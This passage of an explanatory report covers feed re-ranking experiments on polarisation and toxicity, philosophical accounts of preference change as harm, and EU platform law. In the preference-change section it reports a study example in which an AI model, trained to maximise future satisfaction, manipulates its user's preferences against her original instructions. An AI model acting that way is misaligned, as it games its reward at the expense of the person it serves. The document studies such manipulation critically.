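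In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used this method with 1,256 American X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four, called "hostile" here, made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

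The experiment lasted ten days. For the first three, the extension did not change the order of posts. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and showed other participants extra hostile posts, taken from the feeds of other people in the study. Chenyan Jia, a co-author, told Northeastern University that the team was concerned about censorship and so did not remove any posts.

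The table compares each treated group with its own control group. Warmth, anger and sadness are on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards other party, surveyed in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
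| Anger, surveyed in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, surveyed in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All the effects on warmth and emotions in the table are statistically significant but imprecisely estimated. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-degree rise in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06. Two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as Piccardi and colleagues had predicted, which is reassuring. The researchers found no lasting effect on emotions in the survey afterwards, and they did not test whether the change in warmth lasted beyond the following day.

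Oddly, removing nearly all hostile posts changed participants' warmth about as much as adding 23% more. If warmth changed in proportion to exposure, the reduction should have had about four times the effect of the increase. The estimates are too imprecise to rule that out. The added posts also matched participants' own politics, so they probably attacked the opposing party more consistently than the posts removed from the other group's feeds did.

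Piccardi and colleagues think they found an effect, unlike the Meta experiments, because they targeted polarising content directly. Changing the mix of sources or switching to a chronological feed affects such content only indirectly. Their participants also saw more political content, which made up about a third of their feeds, compared with about an eighth for the Facebook participants in 2020. Piccardi and colleagues had excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political.

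### Ranking for agreement across a divide

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. X uses a version of it in Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts. Suppose Democrats would rate Post A 5 out of 5 and Republicans would rate it 2, while Post B would get 4 and 3. Both average 3.5, but a bridging system can score each post by its lower rating, which ranks B first with a 3 to A's 2.

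Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this idea and several related ones on Facebook, X and Reddit. They chose three ranking algorithms through a competition and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 American adults had either their usual feeds or one of these five:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
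- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same but also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar material.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of either party, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value, using the lower-of-two-ratings rule.
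- **Add News** inserted stories on topics the user already followed, from 95 reliable news sources across the political spectrum.

The formula for Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic was

score = b − ½r − ½t,

where b is the average rating for constructive qualities, r the rating for manipulative rhetoric such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and t the rating for toxicity. A post with b = 0.6, r = 0.2 and t = 0.4 scores 0.3. A blander post with b = 0.5 and no manipulative or toxic language scores 0.5 and ranks higher.

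The table gives standardised effects for the two survey measures and effects in minutes a day for time spent. An asterisk marks effects significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Affective polarisation | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
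| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The polarisation index combined people's warmth towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends from it. It fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other fell by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40, although this change was not quite significant at the 5% level on its own. Participants seemed to become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own.

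Only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarisation significantly on their own. The experiment was too small to detect differences between the five rankings, so these two may not be the most effective. All five estimates were reductions, which supports the pooled result.

The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Even Add News didn't improve news knowledge. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. There is some risk that the fall in polarisation is due to chance, since the study had ten main outcomes and the p-value for this one is only about 0.02. But four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarisation, so the researchers didn't pick out this result afterwards.

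People reported slightly worse experiences when asked, for example, whether they had recently learned something useful or seen something that affected them negatively. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts that people didn't follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and challenges to people's assumptions can be unpleasant, and that Challenging Stereotypes may also have replaced posts that people valued.

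### Attrition and desktop-only treatment

The experiment lost many participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey in January. Treated and control participants dropped out at similar rates, so the comparison between them should be fair. But people willing to keep such an extension for months may react differently from other users, and the smaller sample made every estimate less precise.

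The rankers also affected only a small part of most participants' social media use, and for many it was about a tenth or less. Participants had to spend at least 30% of their social media time on a computer, but the extension recorded an average of only about 8.5 minutes a day across the three platforms. Just over half of participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media.

Much of the effect on polarisation may have come from X. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before treatment, polarisation fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, though the difference from the full sample could be due to chance.

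### What a platform might lose

Time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. These changes are small in absolute terms but fairly large relative to such short daily use. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could reduce polarisation without losing engagement, though they say they don't know why X differed.

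The size of the rise on X is uncertain too. The pooled figures for time nearly match those for the two Uprank Bridging rankers alone, while a simple average of all five rankers gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X. The statistical model compares people with the same starting date, and most of the control group started in September, as those two rankers did. The other three started in October, so they probably had little influence on the pooled figures. Still, time on X rose under four of the five rankers.

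Removing toxic material altogether seems to reduce engagement more. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The extension hid about 7% of posts, comments and replies, those that a classifier predicted at least 30% of people would call toxic. Most of the 742 participants were recruited through Twitter advertisements.

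Overall engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 9%, and participants saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly rival social media. A platform that hides toxic posts may therefore lose some business to competitors that don't.

In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Yet people seemed to want more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones. Profane posts didn't have this effect, and people found them more entertaining than cleaner versions. Some toxic posts thus attract clicks from people who would rather not see them, while others are fun to read, so a platform can't tell from a fall in engagement which kind it has removed.

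Hiding toxic posts may also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid them for six weeks in an experiment with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and loneliness rose by 0.34. Hiding a similar number of harmless posts at random had no such effect. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users, so the researchers think people also learn from hostile posts what their friends and political allies care about. They suggest labelling toxic posts so that users can choose whether to open them. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic moved toxic posts lower in the feed without hiding them, and had no detectable effect on well-being.

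### What people believe about each other

Feeds can also affect what people think others believe. William Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, so the researchers didn't need a browser extension. They randomly assigned each of 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of the most prolific and extreme accounts.

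Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that after the election, people with the engagement-ranked feed saw 57% more political posts than people with the chronological one. They also overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party. Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated others' tolerance of toxic posts, but a quotation from Brady in the Northwestern article implies that they overestimated it. The Kellogg version is more likely to be right, because it fits Brady's explanation that users saw toxic posts provoke fights and concluded that people disapproved.

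The redesigned feed contained less toxic material than the engagement-ranked one, and its users judged others' views of toxic posts more accurately. After the election they also enjoyed Bluesky more. Kellogg Insight presents the drop in toxicity as a by-product of making extreme users less prominent, but according to Northwestern, the algorithm also makes toxic posts less likely to appear. Bluesky's users lean left, so the effects could differ on a more politically mixed platform.

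The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a laboratory experiment on beliefs about facts and political questions. First, 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. The researchers then asked 1,000 others for their beliefs on the same topics, showed them feeds of three posts, and asked again. For some people, software picked the posts most popular with their own political side. Their beliefs became more polarised and less accurate than under any other ranking tested, although they rated these posts as more insightful.

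Bridging-based ranking brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics. "Intelligence-based" ranking promoted posts expected to make the group's beliefs more accurate, and sometimes succeeded. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes the support for both methods as partial, with results that varied by topic. Participants also read three posts and answered immediately, which is very different from months of scrolling. The high ratings for the misleading feeds are consistent with platforms' own surveys, in which users often call misinformation informative.

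### Too small to matter, or an underestimate

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree reduction with the gap between American partisans, which has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year. On that basis, the rankers reversed about two and a half years of growth. On their main index, the fall was 0.027 s.d., which reverses only about one year's growth if affective polarisation grew by 1.1 s.d. over 40 years, as Cunningham estimates. An effect that small is within the margin of error of the Meta experiments, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

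Empathy and support for violence didn't change, and some political scientists doubt whether affective polarisation does much damage to democracy. People who feel one degree warmer towards their opponents may not treat them any differently.

Stray and colleagues think that a platform adopting their rankers would see larger effects than their experiment did, for three reasons. The platform could also change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Users who became less polarised might share less polarising material with their friends. Journalists, politicians and other creators would also have a reason to write posts that did well under the new ranking, which they didn't have when the experiment changed the feeds of only a few thousand scattered people.

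On the argument about phones, if the experiment changed a tenth of someone's use and the effect grew in proportion, changing all of it would reduce polarisation by 0.27 standard deviations. But Piccardi and colleagues found that very different changes in exposure had similar effects, so there is little reason to assume proportionality.

Evidence is mixed on whether changing people's feeds changes how they behave. In the 2025 experiment on toxic text, participants' own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. However, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) found no such change in two randomised trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. On Bluesky, the engagement-ranked feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared either.

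Creators respond to ranking formulas, as Facebook learned when publishers complained about what its 2018 formula encouraged them to produce. With a bridging formula, creators might write more carefully for both sides, or they might learn that the classifier scores personal stories and compassion highly and fill the feed with made-up sentimental stories. The effect of a platform-wide change could therefore be smaller or larger than in the experiment.

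Re-ranking has an advantage over most other ways of reducing polarisation, such as a single conversation with an opponent, because it works every time someone opens the app. The other methods raise warmth by 5.4 degrees on average, according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite, but there are doubts about how long the effect lasts. In the Challenge, the rankers had been running for about three or four months by the final survey, so their effect was probably more than a reaction to novelty.

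To measure the effects on friends and creators, a platform would have to assign whole communities to different rankings, so that users shared a ranking with most of the people they follow. Some members of the Challenge team are building GreenEarth, open-source ranking software that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose feeds of this kind. Its users will be people who wanted a less divisive feed, so researchers will still need random assignment to learn how the ranking affects everyone else.

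## When a changed preference counts as a harm

Some researchers re-rank feeds to make people warmer towards their political opponents. A feed can also train a taste for celebrity gossip. Most of us would probably judge these two changes differently, but it is hard to explain why without some view of what makes a change in preferences good or bad for a person.

Economists usually treat people as worse off when they get less of what they want. That works only while their wants stay the same, because a feed that changes what people want also changes the standard for judging it. In the earlier example, twenty gossip videos are worth 10 to a woman by her original tastes and 18 by the tastes the videos gave her, while twenty cookery videos are worth 12 by either. A change may still count as a harm for four main reasons: it leaves the person worse off, it bypassed their judgement, they would rather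 not have changed, or many small changes together damage public life.

### Worse off by whose standard

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but content. The assistant has done a good job by her final preferences, although the Alice who gave the instructions might be horrified.

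Another of their examples is closer to a feed. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him one counts as −100 by his original preferences. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and each one after that counts as +100. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment gets −100, then +100, then +100, so by the third step it has gained by converting him. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning add up clicks in much the same way.

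Judging only by a person's earlier preferences has odd results too. If Bob is already a believer when the system starts, it will keep him one and reconvert him if he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose great ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he dislikes once he is living it.

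Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including the person's earlier, current and final preferences and those they would have had without the system. Each standard either permits influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the system can often do nothing. The numbers alone may not determine whether a change is harmful. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the figures stay the same, but many parents would approve of the change.

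The most careful of the eight standards permits a system only if the person would prefer it to having no system, judged by every set of preferences they might come to have. Suppose the woman in the gossip example would otherwise have spent the time on something worth 9 by any of her possible tastes. Gossip is worth at least 10, so it passes. Cookery passes too, and the standard doesn't rank one above the other, because each is better by some of her tastes. If the alternative were worth 11, gossip would fail because it is worth less than that by her original tastes, while cookery would still pass. The result depends on what she would have done without the feed, which the platform doesn't record.

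### Wants that shrink to fit

Philosophers have long had a reason not to treat people's satisfaction as proof that they have lost nothing. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which adjust to whatever is available. The fox in the fable, for example, is content without the grapes he can't reach because he has decided they are sour. Elster contrasted this unnoticed adjustment with deliberate character planning, in which someone who can't afford to travel, say, sets out to enjoy walks near home.

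A feed could have a similar effect. A reader whose feed stops including long articles may gradually stop missing them, and a satisfaction survey would then show no problem. The analogy with the fox and the grapes is imperfect, because the fox cannot reach the grapes, but the reader can still find the articles by searching.

Elster also suggested how to tell an adapted preference from one based on experience. An adapted preference should reverse when the old options return, but someone who has tried both options and learned which they like should keep the new preference. On Spotify, differences in listening shrank quickly after the podcast experiment ended, which looks more like adaptation than learning and suggests that any harm was easy to undo.

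Martha Nussbaum used adaptive preferences to argue for an objective standard. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme reached them. She did not want to rely on what people in such circumstances say they want, so she drew up a list of capabilities that everyone should have, including bodily health, practical reason and play. By that standard, a feed that deprives a teenager of two hours' sleep a night can harm him even if he is happy to lose them. But the list cannot show that cookery videos are better for him than gossip.

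Many adapted preferences are also reasonable, as Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009). A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has adapted to what is available, but it would be strange to discount her love of chess for that reason.

Some changes are so large that people can't compare their lives before and after. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't know in advance what becoming parents will be like for them, and that parenthood may change what they care about. They therefore can't decide by predicting how satisfied they would be. She suggests that they can instead choose whether to discover what the new life is like. Watching gossip videos for a month is a far smaller change, but someone who has never watched them also can't be sure what she would come to enjoy. Prospective parents usually know that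 they are making a choice, but a user may not know that the feed could change her tastes.

### Influence that bypasses judgement

On another view, whether a changed preference is a harm depends on how the change came about. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly steering someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Rational persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are done in the open. Manipulation harms people by undermining their autonomy, which is their capacity to make their own decisions for reasons they would endorse.

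This harm doesn't depend on how things turn out. If someone secretly steers a man into eating well and exercising, he becomes healthier but no longer understands why he acts as he does. Susser and colleagues allow that a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm, for instance when manipulating someone is the only way to save their life. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also treats disrespect for autonomy as a wrong separate from any damage that manipulation does.

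It is less clear how far this applies to ranked feeds. The influence is partly hidden, because users may know that software picks their posts without knowing why it picked a particular one. Intention is harder to establish. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, describe a test based on what a system does. Under this test, a system aims at a result if it could have acted differently, can recognise the result when it happens, predicts that its action will lead to the result, and benefits from it.

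The simulated recommender that showed left-wing users right-wing articles, making them more partisan and more likely to click, comes close to meeting these conditions. Software that only predicts the next click doesn't meet them, even if it changes people's tastes just as much, because it makes no prediction about those tastes. So two feeds could have the same effect on a user even though only one manipulated her. The company could still be to blame for the other feed's effect, especially if its staff noticed the effect and kept the ranking because of it.

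In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that manipulation does not always reduce autonomy. They imagine an app called Breakthrough, which encourages people to question social conventions and reconsider their goals. One user, Cordula, stops seeing several old friends and trains for a triathlon, and on reflection she endorses these changes. They think the app has manipulated her although she remains autonomous. But Cordula knows what the app is for and uses it for that reason, so Susser and colleagues could reply that its influence was not hidden and therefore not manipulation.

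Klenk and Hancock's other argument is harder to answer. If someone endorses what she does, we can ask where the endorsement came from, and then where its source came from. Manipulation could have entered at any point. They conclude that researchers need evidence to show that a technology reduces autonomy and can't derive that claim from a definition.

Researchers could get such evidence by revealing the influence. Susser and colleagues argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account. Suppose researchers found in an experiment that a feed had shifted a group's opinions. They could then tell a random half of the group what the feed had promoted and why. If that half moved back towards their old opinions, the feed had probably relied on their not knowing. If they didn't, the posts may have persuaded them fairly, or people may have been reluctant to admit a mistake.

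Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a measure called "pull", which platforms could calculate from data they already have. It is the value a feed provides its user, as a share of the most the platform could have provided given what it knows about that user's preferences. Suppose three posts are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a user. With the usual discount for position, the best order is worth 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76. If an advertiser pays to put the least valuable post at the top, the total falls to 3.89, so the pull is 82%. Pull would show when a platform had sold too much of its users' attention, but not when it had changed their tastes, because it is calculated from their current preferences.

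### Losing the ability to direct attention

Some philosophers worry less about particular preferences than about people's ability to form and follow them. In *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018), James Williams argues that "distraction" is too mild a word for what digital technology does. He describes three kinds of light that it can block. The spotlight guides what people do in the moment, the starlight guides them towards their higher goals and values, and the daylight stands for the basic capacities they need to run their lives. In a passage quoted in a review from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he includes "all the yous you could have been" in what people give up when they attend to something.

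Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, make the worry about capacities more precise by treating attending well as a moral skill, which people acquire by practice and can lose. Someone can go wrong in what they attend to, how much, in what way, and for what reasons. A babysitter who attends only to a phone all evening has been negligent even if the child sleeps soundly throughout. A man who reads about a friend's depression only because her posts keep appearing in his feed, and who forgets her when they stop, isn't being much of a friend, even though the software directed him to the right person.

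Schuster and Lazar fear that people who let software direct their attention will get worse at directing it themselves, much as drivers of partly automated cars stop watching closely enough to step in. They accept that their evidence is indirect, and say that platforms have not given independent researchers the access needed for better experiments.

The comparison with driving may exaggerate the risk. A driver hands over most of a task, whereas someone scrolling still decides many times an hour what to stop at. In the 2020 experiment on phone use, people paid to cut down reported better concentration, which is some evidence that heavy use affects attention. A more relevant study would test whether people notice more about their friends and families after several weeks without a ranked feed. If they did, part of the harm would have fallen on those friends and relatives, who may never have used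 the platform.

### Preferences about preferences

Another approach lets the person whose preferences changed judge whether the change was a harm. In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. He imagined one drug addict who hates his craving and another who is glad of it. Both take the drug, but only the first is acting against his own will. By this standard, a change harms someone if it leaves them with a preference they don't want to have.

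Ashton and Franklin apply the idea to recommender systems. In their terms, someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't has a guilty pleasure, while someone who is glad to enjoy it has a "righteous" one. They point out that people don't necessarily want to be rid of their guilty pleasures. A platform that hid everything its users felt guilty about would therefore annoy many of them. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, a football fan who faintly wishes he liked opera probably doesn't want a feed full of it.

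This standard explains why we can judge Bob's conspiracy theories and the child's piano lessons differently although the numbers are the same. Bob doesn't want to become a believer, while the child may well want to be someone who enjoys playing. By the same standard, the gossip feed harmed the woman only if she herself minds how it changed her.

But meta-preferences can change as well. Alice at first wanted to resist junk food, and the assistant gradually removed that wish, so she has no grounds for complaint under her final meta-preferences. An addictive product would also pass the test if it made people glad to be addicted.

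Judging harm only by the meta-preferences people had beforehand would deal with Alice's case but create other problems. A gay teenager whose family taught him to wish he were straight may find videos in his feed that help him give up that wish. The feed has harmed him by the standard of his earlier meta-preferences, but few people outside his family would call this a harm.

Franklin and colleagues therefore also consider people's preferences about how their preferences form. Someone may accept a change that comes from learning or practice and object to the same change if it comes from a subliminal message. The teenager would probably say he learned something from the videos, while Alice might object to the soothing if she found out what it was for.

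Ashton and Franklin's proposal to ask for consent has a precedent in film classification, which warns viewers what a film contains without predicting how it will affect them. They also suggest that a platform tell users what preferences it has inferred. A user wrongly identified as a fan of 1970s musicals could then correct the mistake before musicals filled her feed. Some people would find this tiresome, and others wouldn't have settled answers, as the frequent revisions in the YouTube Shorts experiment suggest. But users could at least object before their habits had changed.

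### Damage to public life

A change in preferences can matter to a whole country even if everyone whose preferences changed is happy with the result. If a feed moved one voter in 200 from one party to the other, the gap between the parties would change by one percentage point, enough to decide a close election.

Every successful political campaign changes votes, so changing votes can't by itself make hidden influence a harm. Susser and colleagues argue that democratic institutions should register decisions people have made for themselves, so hidden influence on enough voters undermines those institutions, whichever side gains.

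Small effects can also combine in ways that no single user intends. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics compares social media platforms to slot machines and argues that platforms designed around individuals still have collective effects. Its main example is online moral outrage. Someone may spend ten seconds condemning a stranger's foolish remark and feel a little better afterwards, but the stranger may receive thousands of such messages.

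The students who would pay to have TikTok switched off across their campus illustrate a collective harm that doesn't require anyone's tastes to change. Researchers could measure this harm by the students' own preferences, which is rarely possible for damage to public life.

Judging whether a changed preference is a harm often requires deciding what a healthy public life is. Less hostility between parties may not be an improvement if people who feel warmer towards their opponents also protest less about things that deserve protest. Leaving Facebook before the 2020 election reduced political participation, mostly online, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that was a loss.

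### The case against calling it harm

People shape one another's preferences all the time. A good teacher tries to give pupils new interests that they couldn't have asked for. Friends pass on music, politics and slang, often without noticing. Parents influence what their children want for years before they are old enough to consent, and advertisers have been paid to change what people want for centuries. If we set aside every preference that somebody else had helped to cause, people would have very few left. So we can't object to a feed merely because it changed what someone wants.

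Platforms also have no neutral feed to go back to. Even a chronological or random one will encourage some tastes over others.

The most serious part of the objection is that a regulator with the power to forbid harmful preference shifts would have to decide which desires are better than others, and people with unpopular tastes or opinions would have good reason to worry. X's ranked feed, for example, moved some users' opinions to the right. A government that called this a harm would have to treat a shift to the left the same way, and many citizens would doubt that it would. People who enjoy gossip would also lose something they value because of effects on taste that nobody has yet shown to last.

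Those who favour regulation can reply that feeds differ from teachers and friends in scale, opacity and purpose. On scale, Schuster and Lazar note that a close friend knows a person's weaknesses but has little reach, while a billboard reaches a whole city but uses no information about the people who pass it. A recommender system combines detailed information about each person with enormous reach. This makes any harm larger, but it would make a benefit larger too, so scale alone doesn't show that the influence is bad.

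Feeds are more opaque than teachers. A pupil can ask a teacher why the class is reading a certain book, but even the engineers can't give a user a comparable reason for seeing a particular post, because the prediction comes from a neural network with a vast number of numerical settings. The contrast with friends is weaker, since people seldom know exactly how a friend's taste influenced their own. Opacity also makes abuse harder to detect. The Regulatory Review notes that deceptive designs may alter preferences gradually and aren't always easy to tell from legitimate persuasion.

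The argument from purpose is the strongest. A teacher should encourage a love of reading for the pupils' sake, and parents can complain if she has some other motive. A system that maximised engagement would encourage whichever tastes produced the most engagement. Advertisers serve their own interests too, but people know what an advertisement is for and can discount it. They are less likely to discount a stranger's video that software chose for them. A company may fear losing dissatisfied users, but that gives users little protection when the company has changed what satisfies them.

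The lack of a neutral feed matters less than it first seems, because researchers can compare two real feeds and ask which one people would choose for themselves. Rules based on an objective standard of welfare or of a healthy public life carry the greatest danger of officials ranking other people's desires. The danger is much smaller for rules that rely on each person's own ranking, such as a duty to honour a request for less gossip. A ban on hidden techniques, whatever they promote, wouldn't require anyone to rank desires.

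### The evidence each kind of harm would need

The table pairs each of the five effects of feeds with each of the four accounts of harm. Each cell gives evidence that would help show a harm of that kind.

| Effect | Person worse off | Judgement bypassed | Conflict with meta-preferences | Damage to public life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Better sleep, health or satisfaction after a randomised cut in use | Shorter visits once people learn how the feed keeps them watching | Hours spent compared with hours people had said they wanted to spend | Less volunteering or local news reading in places with heavier use |
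| Use against one's own wishes | Higher well-being among people given effective time limits | Features that hold people only while they are unaware of them | Willingness to pay for limits on one's own use | Willingness to pay for everyone to stop |
| Changed tastes | A loss by earlier, later and well-informed tastes alike | New tastes that fade when people learn where they came from | Meta-preferences recorded before the feed could affect them | Fewer shared interests across whole communities |
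| Changed political attitudes | Less accurate beliefs, or choices people later regret | Opinions that move back when researchers reveal what the feed promoted | People's views on how they came to hold the new opinion | Changes in trust, votes or policy between communities with different rankings |
| Effects on society | Costs to individuals, including non-users | Citizens less able to find and weigh opposing arguments | The feed most people would choose for everybody | Weaker journalism or science where reach depends more on engagement |

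The evidence is strongest where people use a feed against their own wishes. In the 2020 phone experiment, people were on average willing to give up money to keep limits on their own use. This directly supports the meta-preference account, without anyone else deciding how long people should spend on their phones. The small gain in well-being among people paid to cut down also gives some support to the welfare account.

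To count changed tastes as a harm, researchers would first have to show that feeds cause lasting shifts on real platforms. The X experiment did establish a change in political opinions, but that alone isn't enough to determine whether the participants would endorse the change or whether the feed bypassed their judgement. Someone who read an activist's post, thought about it and changed her mind has done what citizens in a democracy are expected to do.

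### Lost time and altered preferences in law

Any law against these effects would have to define the harm. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, proposed that it cover harm to people's time and to their right to an "un-manipulated opinion", as well as physical and psychological harm. An essay on the OECD's AI website, *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, recommended adding time and autonomy to the Act's list of harms. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman wanted the Act to prohibit systems that purposefully and materially distort people's preferences, as well as those that distort behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022) recommended adding societal harm to cover damage to public life. Recital 29 of the Act (on the law firm Mishcon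 de Reya's website) gives effects on health and financial interests as examples of significant harm.

Franklin and colleagues argue that a law that covers only behaviour would miss slow effects. A system might change what someone wants this year without any visible result, and the new preference might lead to a harmful decision several years later. By then, few people would connect the decision with the feed.

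Lost time would be easier to prove, since phones record how long people use them, but people can spend many hours on something, such as a good novel, without losing anything. A law could instead count the time that a platform induced people to spend beyond limits they had set for themselves. The evidence is best for this kind of harm, but the law would protect only people who had set a limit.

Altered preferences would be much harder to handle. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike something, a definition broad enough to include the effect of hearing a good song. The words "purposefully and materially" narrow their proposal, but a court would still have to decide what counts as distortion, and therefore what the person would or should have wanted without it. *Identifying harm in manipulative artificial intelligence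 practices* warns that even the draft Act's existing requirement of harm would be difficult to apply.

Carroll and colleagues found no satisfactory standard even when they assumed they knew all of a person's possible preferences and how each would arise, and a court would know far less. A regulator could avoid some of the difficulty by examining the company's conduct, asking whether it looked for changes in its users' tastes, what it found, and whether it kept a design because of those changes.

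## European law: systemic risk, manipulation and addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) works mainly by examining companies' conduct. It requires the largest platforms to look for harm that their ranking might cause and try to reduce it. If they don't, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The EU's AI Act also bans certain manipulative uses of AI.

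The Commission has also proposed two laws that deal with addictive design, the KIDS Act in September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) on 11 November 2026. Neither is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must first agree on each text, and they may change it substantially.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Five articles of the DSA matter most for ranked feeds. Articles 25 and 27 apply to all but the smallest platforms, while the others apply only to "very large" ones, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

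| Article | What a regulator must show | What the platform must do |
|---|---|---|
| 25: manipulative interfaces | The design deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their free and informed choices | Stop using the design |
| 27: ranking criteria | The terms of service don't explain the main criteria clearly | Explain the criteria and any options for changing them |
| 34: systemic risks | The company did not assess the risks diligently | Assess them at least once a year |
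| 35: mitigation | The company's measures are not reasonable, proportionate and effective | Reduce the risks, for example by changing the ranking |
| 38: profiling | Users have no feed that works without profiling | Offer at least one |

Article 25 applies more easily to a hard-to-find cancel button than to the order of posts. It also excludes practices that EU consumer and data protection law already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Article 27 does not require companies to disclose exact ranking weights, so a company can comply without revealing how much more a reply counts than a like.

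Article 38 gives people the right to a feed that isn't based on profiling, which is the use of personal data to infer things about someone, such as their interests. A platform can comply by offering a chronological feed, and can keep its personalised feed as the default. In the 2020 experiments, a chronological feed cut time on Facebook by about a fifth but had no detectable effect on political attitudes. On X, people who switch to a chronological feed still see the accounts that the algorithm led them to follow. Article 38 may therefore do more to protect people's time than their opinions.

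Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require companies to assess and reduce risks that include actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse, elections, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The Commission has to show that a company assessed a risk badly or did too little about it, but not that its feed harmed any particular person.

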